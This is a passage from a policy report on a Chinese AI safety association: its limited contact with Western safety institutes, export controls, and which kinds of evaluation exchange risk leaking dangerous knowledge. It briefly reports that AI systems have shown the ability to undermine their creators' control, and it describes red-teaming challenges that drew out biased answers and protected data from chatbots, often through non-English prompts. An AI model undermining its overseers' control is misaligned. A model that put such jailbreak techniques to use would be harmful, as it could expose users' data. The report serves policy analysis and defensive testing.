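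A legal right for CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory to examine models before release would change what Chinese developers do more than further promises would. The association might not deserve credit for that change, since the government could grant the right to either body directly. To show that it does its own safety work, the association would need to hire staff and publish evaluations that its members could not or would not have produced on their own.

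## What contact it has had with Western institutes since the launch

The association says it exists to represent China in dialogue with AI safety bodies abroad, but it has done little of this. Between February 2025 and early December 2026 it hosted Western scientists and think tanks at three events, and people from the association attended one meeting with a visiting nonprofit. There is no public record of a joint test, a written agreement or an exchange of staff between the association and the safety institutes of Britain, the United States, the EU, France, Canada or Singapore.

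The association's members and leading figures met Westerners much more often, usually under other names.

| Date | Contact | Western side | The association's part | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Launch in Paris | Academics, think tanks, an industry body | Host | Founding initiative |
| 22–25 July 2025 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, Shanghai | Hinton, Bengio and others | None; Yao, Xue and Fu signed | "Shanghai Consensus" |
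| 26 July 2025 | Safety plenary at the World AI Conference | Hinton, Bengio, Patterson | Organiser | Updated commitments for Chinese companies |
| Late July 2025 | Workshop on early warning and crises | Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups | None; two Tsinghua centres co-hosted | None |
| Late 2025 | Launch of a research network, AIR Net | A Cambridge professor | None; Zeng co-led it | Joint statement |
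| 4 December 2025 | Roundtable at Tsinghua | UK National Committee on China | None; Xue chaired | None known |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | Brookings, Oxford researchers | None; a Tsinghua researcher attended | None |
| 6 March 2026 | Visit to Tsinghua | Safe AI Forum | Unnamed experts attended | None |
| 29 April 2026 | Panel at the US Capitol | Senator Sanders, two scientists | None; Xue and Zeng spoke | None beyond the public warning |
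| By early June 2026 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, London | Bengio, Russell and others | None; Yao signed | London Declaration |
| 18 July 2026 | Closed workshop in Shanghai | Delegation members, embassy officials | Organiser | Organisers' summary |

### Events under the association's own name

The Institute for AI International Governance did not list any government safety institute among the organisations at the Paris launch. Duncan Cass-Beggs, one of the guests, said that a global network of such institutes would be key to governing AI safely and could become the foundation of a broader framework.

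The association's next big event was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, on 26 July 2025. The Western guests included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern neural networks, Yoshua Bengio, and David Patterson, an American winner of the Turing Award. They came as individual scientists. Concordia AI names nobody from a Western safety institute among the notable participants, although someone less prominent could have been in the audience.

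A speaker from China, CAICT head Yu Xiaohui, probably made the remarks most useful to a foreign institute. Yu warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The British and American institutes test for some of these dangers, but the plenary produced no plan for joint research on them. The plenary's only document, the updated safety commitments, was for Chinese companies.

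Western visitors could already discuss safety at the conference before the association existed. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance there in 2025, compared with 15 in 2024. The association's session was more prominent, because no main forum or plenary at the conference had focused on safety before. A vice mayor of Shanghai opened the session, and Huo Fupeng of the planning commission confirmed the government's support there. According to AI Frontiers, the association's panels that summer covered subjects including the risks that AI agents could pose to whole systems.

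The next contact in the association's name was much smaller. On 6 March 2026, staff of the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, visited Tsinghua University's I-AIIG. People from CAICT and unnamed experts from the association attended, according to the institute's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026). The visitors presented research on how countries might design agreements on extreme AI risks and check that others were complying. A CAICT engineer talked about safety practices in industry.

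This meeting modestly supports the hope that the association would make it easier to find the right people in China. A foreign group met researchers from Tsinghua, CAICT and the association together in one place. However, the Safe AI Forum hardly needed the introduction, since it already worked with Andrew Yao, and its delegation met him at another Tsinghua college that month.

### The closed workshop of July 2026

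The association organised its workshop of 18 July 2026 with four co-hosts, three of them at Tsinghua. More than 70 Chinese and foreign participants came. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies, according to the Institute for AI International Governance.

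It is unclear whether anyone from a Western safety institute was there. The institute did not name any foreign participants or their organisations in its account. A British delegation might have included someone from the AI Security Institute, but it could just as well have been made up of academics and business people. The association's stated purpose is to work with such bodies, so the organisers had good reason to mention a visiting safety institute. Their silence suggests that none came, unless the visitors asked for discretion.

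The embassy officials' attendance at the workshop is the clearest sign of contact with foreign governments at any of the association's events. The officials could tell their governments about Yao's work on automated testing and the Shanghai laboratory's plan for grading safety practices, but attending did not commit their embassies to anything.

The participants discussed evaluation methods, whether countries could recognise one another's standards, and the role of AI safety institutes. Yao argued for open methods and shared standards, because safety "cannot be achieved through isolation". There is no joint statement or project in the published account, which ends with a general promise of more exchanges with foreign institutes.

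That same day, Xue Lan's institute drew more than 300 people to its own forum on global AI governance, according to *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), from Tsinghua University's I-AIIG. The institute's partners for the event were an international governance association and a United Nations University project. Tsinghua can clearly attract foreign guests without using the association's name.

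### Contacts through members and leading figures

Some of these relationships are older than the association. On 14 January 2025, four weeks before the Paris launch, a British delegation discussed AI safety over lunch at Xue's institute, according to *UK-China Lunch Meeting on AI Governance at Tsinghua University's I-AIIG* (2025). Chris Jones of the British science department led the delegation. A Foreign Office director of the same name, probably the same man, co-chaired the official UK-China dialogue on AI in Beijing that May, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

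The association seems to have missed an opportunity during the July 2025 conference. Concordia AI hosted a workshop there on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, together with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres. The association was not a host, although its founding initiative calls for early warning of catastrophic risks and two of its best-known figures, Xue and Fu Ying, lead the Tsinghua centres. The discussion was confidential, so its effects are hard to judge.

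Zeng Yi also helped to start a separate body with a confusingly similar name, the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, or AIR Net. He launched it in late 2025 with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and they issued a statement on the responsibilities of researchers. The Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University published an account of the launch. The network's Chinese name differs from the association's by only two words, with "international" replacing "China" and "governance" replacing "safety". Unlike the association, AIR Net has a Western co-chair.

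On 4 December 2025 a delegation from the UK National Committee on China visited Tsinghua to discuss the risks of frontier models and other subjects. Xue chaired the discussion as dean of his institute, according to I-AIIG's *UK National Committee on China Delegation Visits I-AIIG* (2025). The delegation did not represent Britain's safety institute.

### The India summit

China sent a smaller delegation to the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 than it had sent to the Paris summit, and gave fewer speeches. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* contrasts this with the association's highly visible launch a year earlier. The India summit would have been a natural place for the association to appear again, since it was the successor to the Paris summit and the International Network planned to meet there.

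Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese side. He promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the benefits of open-source models. Neither IAPS nor the Tsinghua institute's own report mentions any activity by the association in India.

People from one of its member organizations did attend. Liang Zheng, Xue's deputy, was the Chinese expert in one of the summit's working groups. His colleague Wang Jingyu went to India with the delegation and took part in a Frontier AI Safety Science Dialogue, which the Brookings Institution co-hosted. Wang also met researchers from Oxford, according to *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026), from Tsinghua University's I-AIIG.

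The low profile does not show that Beijing had lost interest in the association. IAPS points out that the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday, and reports from before the summit suggested that China meant to observe without dominating the conversation. The association, which is concerned with catastrophic risk, also had less reason to attend than it had in Paris, because the summit's declaration did not mention frontier AI.

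### The panel with Senator Sanders

Senator Bernie Sanders brought Xue and Zeng together with Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, for a panel in the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. Xue and Zeng joined by video, and neither appeared on behalf of the association. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes Zeng as dean of Beijing-AISI and Xue as a Tsinghua professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

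Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. All four panellists agreed that prominent warnings like his were not overstated. MIRI quotes Zeng as saying that there was no scientific evidence that a superintelligence could be kept safe enough, and no practical way to do it. Xue called the idea of an AI race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative".

Xue also proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks together, according to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's I-AIIG. Such joint work is close to the association's stated purpose, but the Tsinghua account does not give the association a role or report that anyone in Washington agreed to set up a zone.

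Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes the event as a break with the view in both parties that AI is a race against China. In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, published by the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, Stoll accused Sanders of working with people "closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party". One partisan article does little harm to a senator with a safe national following, but the American safety institute, whose new head lost his job after four days, has more reason to avoid this sort of attention.

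### The International Network since 2024

The association has not joined the International Network. The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, where they adopted its new name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members that founded the network in 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives the same list for the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, held alongside a large machine-learning conference.

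There is no public sign that the association applied to join the network or that the members refused it. Its absence may not mean that the members are keeping China out, because the network had not admitted anyone else by the Seoul meeting and may simply not be expanding. India is not a member either, although it announced a safety institute in January 2025 and hosted a summit at which the network planned to meet.

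It is harder to establish whether the association has observed a meeting. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions in San Francisco in November 2024, before the association was announced. The San Diego meeting included exchanges with researchers and companies, and people from industry and civil society came to Seoul, so a Chinese scientist could have attended either as an ordinary guest. The official accounts of those two meetings don't mention China or the association.

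The network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its title before the end of 2025. This is slightly awkward for the association, which had introduced itself earlier that year as China's equivalent of such an institute. The network's narrower subject should make Chinese participation easier in one respect, since measuring what a model can do is less political than deciding who may build it. So far, no invitation has been made public.

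### Agreement without contact

The network and the association's scientists already agree on a good deal about testing. After San Diego, the network's members published shared principles, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also consider how a model behaves in different languages and cultures. Yao has made a similar call for open methods and repeatable tests.

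By the Seoul meeting, the network had turned some of this into its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, keeping proper logs, and getting a model to perform at its best so that a test does not underestimate it. It is public, so CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory can follow it without belonging to the network.

But Chinese evaluators learn less from reading the guidance than they would from taking part. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran their joint test in 2024, they found that small differences in method could change the results. Evaluators are more likely to notice such differences when they run the same test and compare notes. Chinese evaluators miss that experience, and the network loses their knowledge of how models behave in Chinese.

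Western institutes have meanwhile studied Chinese models on their own. The AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models with published weights. It found that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute did not need a Chinese partner's help because anyone can download the models.

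That may not last. In July 2026, Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, according to news reports that Graylin and colleagues cite, though the heads of Chinese laboratories said they felt no pressure to stop publishing weights. If Beijing imposed such limits, Western institutes would have a much stronger reason to want a Chinese counterpart that could test the models and share its findings.

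### What a formal partnership looks like

The association is far from having an arrangement like the partnership Britain and Canada renewed between their institutes in October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments agreed to share information on frontier risks and good testing practice, work together on technical standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Both governments announced the partnership, and each has a named institute to carry it out.

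Britain and Canada are close allies, so China would probably not get the same terms. Even a more modest agreement would need someone on the Chinese side who could assign researchers to a test and decide which results to release. Nobody at the association is known to have that power, so a Western institute that wanted a joint test might do better to approach Shanghai AI Laboratory directly.

Some of the obstacles to contact are on the American side. Washington put one of the association's members, BAAI, on its Entity List in March 2025, which makes American organisations wary of technical contact. Alvin Wang Graylin, who spoke to people at Chinese laboratories and to officials' contacts in Shanghai, found them willing to cooperate but doubtful that the United States would honour an agreement. He also thinks Washington lacks the people to carry out a technical arrangement and the political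 support to sustain one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that even the presidents' summit of September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement.

The association may have had private contact with a Western institute. Officials sometimes prefer to meet quietly, particularly when either side could face criticism at home. But such meetings sometimes become public, as did the one between Britain's institute and Beijing-AISI in October 2024. That is still the clearest known case of a Western safety institute meeting a Chinese counterpart, but it involved a body outside the association and took place four months before the launch.

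### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a useful comparison because they involve many of the same people and have produced more. Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, started them in October 2023, more than a year before the association appeared. The scientists have since met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), from Tsinghua University's IIIS.

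The Shanghai meeting ended on 25 July 2025, the day before the association's plenary. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue signed its statement and then took part in the plenary, so the association may well have owed some of its best-known guests to a meeting that others had organised. The other signatories included Fu Ying, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who advised Elon Musk's company xAI.

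Their statement, the "Shanghai Consensus", called for safety assurances from developers, verifiable red lines on AI behaviour, and research into systems that are safe by design. It warned that some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control, whereas earlier statements had mostly treated the most serious risks as a matter for the future.

The 2026 London meeting focused on a more immediate danger. In its declaration, the signatories warned that within a year people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before, and they expected biological misuse to follow soon after. They called on governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and expand their capacity to test them.

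These statements are not binding, and the scientists sign them as individuals. But Chinese and Western experts drafted them together, which is not true of anything the association has published. Its founding initiative was a Chinese text for foreign readers, and its company commitments came from a Chinese industry alliance.

The association's advantage is supposed to be its closeness to the government. It put officials and foreign scientists on the same stage in July 2025, but Hinton met more senior officials in meetings that did not depend on it. Before the conference he met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, together with Yao and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. During the conference he met a vice minister of science and technology. Official summaries of both meetings mention safety but not the specific risks discussed.

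Most of the contacts since February 2025 would therefore probably have happened without the association. Its own contribution was to give safety a more prominent place at China's main AI conference and, a year later, to bring foreign delegates and embassy officials into a closed discussion of testing. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and others after that conference, thinks Chinese organisations now have much more to offer foreign evaluators than they did at the Paris launch. He names the association, but also Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue's institute, Beijing-AISI and the standards bodies, all of which foreign institutes can already approach directly.

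## What could be exchanged with it, and at what risk

A foreign institute that approaches the association or one of its members still has to decide what to share, even if it trusts the association's scientists. Andrew Yao may mean his warnings, but he cannot control what other Chinese researchers do with a method once they have learned it. Two of the association's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory, develop advanced models, so knowledge that helps their safety researchers could also help them build more capable systems. The US government also accuses BAAI of building models for defence.

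A sceptic may still want some contact with the association, because a criminal could use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital whatever Beijing's motives were for backing the association. Some exchanges carry little risk because the information is already public. Others would show foreign governments how Chinese evaluators work, which is especially useful to anyone who distrusts Chinese promises.

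### How safety research can leak dangerous knowledge

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The research may make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human feedback, for example, improved their performance as well as their safety.
- It may help the rival more than it helps anyone else.
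- It may expose secrets from another field. Researchers who want to know whether AI could attack a country's networks may need to know where those networks are weak.
- A dishonest partner could plant a hidden flaw in shared software or misuse shared computers.

Evaluations can help a rival because they depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. The same techniques work for anyone who has the model. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved models' results on many tasks. A good test for a dangerous ability could also help people who want to build that ability, because they could use the scores to measure their progress.

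How much such a leak matters depends on what the other side already knows. Developers everywhere know to prompt a model to "think step by step", and by 2026 the best Chinese open models were only months behind the leading closed ones. Chinese researchers would probably learn little from an ordinary elicitation technique, but they might learn a lot from a new one, or from a detailed test of whether a model can help someone work with a particular pathogen.

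Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and verification than on infrastructure and evaluations, though the paper doesn't rule out cooperation on the last two. Verification here means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. This is awkward for the association, because CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have most to offer on evaluations.

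*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a scientific meeting in Singapore, takes a more relaxed view. It compares AI safety to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but work together on safety information and standards. It lists certain risk evaluations among the areas where cooperation would benefit both sides. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, although they consider evaluations one of the harder areas.

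### Four kinds of exchange

The table lists four kinds of exchange, starting with the one that usually reveals least.

| Exchange | What the other side learns | Main danger | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary and incident reports | What counts as an incident, and sometimes what went wrong | A detailed report may expose a weakness that nobody has fixed | The alert system that Washington proposed to Beijing in September 2026 |
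| Published methods and tools | Nothing that is not already public | Hidden flaws in shared code | Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of Britain's Inspect software |
| Joint tests on harmless tasks | How the partner works, and how models behave in other languages | A partner may misuse its access to models or test systems | Singapore's red-teaming challenge of 2024 |
| Joint tests of dangerous abilities | How to bring out those abilities, and possibly state secrets | The knowledge helps a rival or a criminal | No public case involving the association |

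The order is only approximate. A shared definition of an incident reveals nothing sensitive, but a full report of a real incident could be more sensitive than any published tool. Many countries would also have to set up a reporting system before they could exchange such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founders of AIR Net, co-led the report for the conference's AI committee.

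In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published shortly before the network first met, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) listed information that institutes could share at very low risk, including how a government set up its institute, which models to test and for what, the software for running tests, and the definition of an AI incident. They expected institutes to be more reluctant to share elicitation techniques or details of how a model is built. Their list resembles the conclusions of Bucknall and colleagues, partly because Lara Thurnherr contributed to both.

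Allies also began with joint testing on harmless tasks, in a test the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran in 2024. Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes might share methods for testing national security risks only where they already share intelligence and have secure systems.

A June 2026 executive order began to create a classified process for evaluations focused on cyber risks, according to Asia Society. The process is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies want to lead it. If it goes ahead, American officials will have even less freedom to discuss such tests with Chinese evaluators.

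### Singapore's work with the Beijing Academy of AI

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a joint red-teaming challenge on cultural bias, a fairly harmless subject, with partner institutes from nine Asian countries. The Chinese partner was BAAI, which later became a member of the association. BAAI took part in its own name because the association launched three months later.

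The partners first helped find experts in language and culture, who agreed in online workshops on the stereotypes that mattered most in their countries. On 5 November, 54 of these experts met in person and tried to get biased answers out of four models. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025) explains that they scored points for getting many harmful answers with few prompts, and for covering a range of topics. Another 308 people took part online in December.

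The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's SEA-LION. The experts behaved like ordinary users, not attackers, and wrote in English and their regional languages. Annotators then judged which answers were harmful, using guidelines that accounted for local expectations.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that the experts obtained 1,335 biased answers in half a day, about 86 percent of them with a single prompt. Questions that sounded positive, such as which Chinese city is the richest, worked particularly well. Regional languages accounted for 69 percent of the successes, which suggests that safeguards work less well outside English, though the experts' language skills also affected the figure.

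The challenge could hardly have helped a military rival. BAAI's side contributed knowledge of Chinese language and culture that Singapore would have struggled to supply alone, and it learned a method that IMDA then published. The testers learned how to make a chatbot repeat prejudices, but nothing about weapons or hacking. However, none of the four models was Chinese, so foreign institutes learned nothing about Chinese models. The challenge is good evidence that joint testing with a Chinese body is practical, but weak evidence that it would reduce catastrophic risk.

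The 2026 challenge came a little closer to sensitive subjects. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract an app's data in English, but got it immediately in Khmer. Such techniques could help someone steal data, though the simplest ones are already well known.

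Concordia AI replaced BAAI as the Chinese partner this time, and IMDA does not explain why. Japan's AI safety institute was also a partner, and the French and South Korean institutes sent observers. A Chinese organisation therefore took part in a test alongside three institutes from the International Network without going through the association.

### The Entity List

Between the two challenges, BAAI became a much riskier partner for Americans. On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods to support China's military modernisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses BAAI and a Beijing company of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but does not give the evidence. BAAI, a government-backed laboratory, said it was "shocked" and called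 itself a private non-profit research institution, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

Anyone sending BAAI an item that falls under US export rules now needs a licence, and officials refuse applications by default. The requirement also covers some products made outside the United States, so it can affect foreign companies.

AI Frontiers points out that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but the exact limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. An American scientist could probably speak at BAAI's yearly conference. It is harder to say whether she could give its researchers unpublished test software, and a cautious university might tell her to avoid all contact.

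The notice does not name the association or its other members, but an American who shared technology with the whole association might also be passing it to BAAI. Dealing separately with Tsinghua or CAICT would reduce this risk, but it would make the association less useful as a single point of contact.

Researchers who work with unlisted Chinese institutions typically also have to follow national guidelines. According to Bucknall and colleagues, these may require them to check a partner's military links, check sanctions lists for its name and consider how someone could misuse the results. Such checks have not ended scientific contact. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data.

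By July 2026 the Entity List and export controls had replaced tariffs as the main complaint among the people Alvin Wang Graylin met in Shanghai. Their most frequent request was to remove companies from American lists. In their report on the visit, Graylin and colleagues mention lobbying by Alibaba and Tencent, but not BAAI. Removing an organisation is harder than adding one, because a majority of the committee in charge can add it, but all members must agree to remove it. The Defense Department, which is the department most concerned about BAAI's alleged military work, has a seat on the committee, so it would have to agree to BAAI's removal.

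### The American institute's changing priorities

The American safety institute has also become a less likely partner. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the government's main contact for AI companies on testing and research (NIST, 2025). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists further tasks, including guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring US "dominance" of international AI standards. An institute with these priorities could still compare tests with Chinese evaluators, but it would find it harder to endorse a standard that Chinese experts had helped to write.

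Chris Fall took over the institute in April 2026, after the White House forced out Collin Burns, and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By October the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a news report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

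The American institute is still producing some public work. By early December NIST was listing a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that people get from advanced AI, and a guide to preparing for incidents during training and testing. Chinese evaluators can read both without any agreement. A joint project would be much harder to arrange, because a Chinese partner could not be sure who would run the American institute in six months.

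### A limited place in the International Network

The International Network could involve Chinese experts without admitting China as a full member. In 2024 Adan and colleagues proposed three levels of membership. Core members would vote and have access to all shared resources. Associate members would join working groups and receive some of the resources, and observers would contribute to particular projects. China could be an associate member, or individual Chinese scientists and institutions could be observers. Britain did something similar at Bletchley Park, where Chinese officials attended only some of the meetings.

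The proposal predates the association's launch, and the association does not fit it well. Associate places are for countries, so giving one to the association would treat it as China's representative, although Beijing has never publicly given it that authority. An observer place would avoid this problem. Temporary working groups might be even safer, because members could end a project that went badly without expelling anyone.

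CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) makes no recommendation about China, but it suggests that new members might first have to show enough expertise to contribute. By that standard, Shanghai AI Laboratory would have a better case for joining than the association, which tests no models itself. The network still consists of its ten founding members, so neither has had the chance to make its case.

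The sceptics' complaint that Beijing gains standing while giving up little applies to all these proposals, since Chinese officials could present even observer status as international recognition. The network could ask for something in return. Adan and colleagues suggest that AI companies should have to show they take safety seriously before they become observers, for example by keeping the promises they made in Seoul. A similar condition might require CAICT to publish its safety results with the models named, and the network would lose little if CAICT refused.

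### Loss of control or misuse

People who favour talks disagree about what the talks should cover. Three Americans travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss the risk of people losing control of AI systems: Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, and Karson Elmgren, a co-author of the Carnegie paper on the association. Kelly presented a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting early warning signs of such a loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), their account of the trip, the three write that they found a basis for structured dialogue, and argue that common cause on risks neither country can manage alone "is not a concession".

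Graylin came back from Shanghai three months later with nearly the opposite advice. He thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make much progress, because Chinese regulators concentrate on controlling information. He expects more interest in stopping third parties from using AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The difference may partly reflect whom they met, since the three Americans spoke at policy forums and Graylin relies largely on laboratories and people close to regulators. Chinese officials have also paid more attention to loss of control since his visit.

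Graylin considers misuse the politically easier subject, but it is technically riskier. A detailed discussion of how AI might help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid could reveal how to do it. Loss of control offers safer topics, such as how to monitor an AI agent and stop it if it misbehaves. Bucknall and colleagues think that joint work on evaluating such monitoring systems would avoid some of the dangers of testing models directly. Talks on misuse might therefore do best to begin with incident reports and emergency contacts, and to leave out the details of weapons tests.

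### Cooperation without trust

Graylin's proposals depend very little on goodwill. His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies while remaining adversaries. For AI, he suggests a shared vocabulary for incidents, a common format for reporting them, and tests whose results both countries would recognise. He also proposes a conditional pilot that would remove a few non-sensitive Chinese companies from American restriction lists. Several people he met in Shanghai supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

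Graylin himself sets out the sceptical case against these ideas. Each could require Washington to give up a lot in return for little from Beijing. Taking companies off the lists would give them real technological capability in exchange for goodwill. Cooperation on "safety" could also make Chinese censorship look respectable. And Beijing has been considering its own limits on AI model exports, though it condemns such restrictions when others impose them.

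He answers that the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong about the consequences. An arrangement can be worthwhile even if China gives up nothing, as long as it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check on the other. He thinks all three of his main proposals meet both conditions without requiring trust.

This is convincing for the shared vocabulary, which gives almost nothing away. It is less convincing for the restriction lists. Graylin calls removal reversible, but while Washington could relist a company, it could not take back the chips or software the company had bought in the meantime.

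Recognising each other's tests falls somewhere in between. American officials would have little reason to accept a result from CAICT without knowing which model it had tested and how. With a shared set of tests, the American institute could download a Chinese model, repeat the harmless tests and compare the scores. It could do this without trusting CAICT, but only while Chinese developers keep publishing their models' weights.
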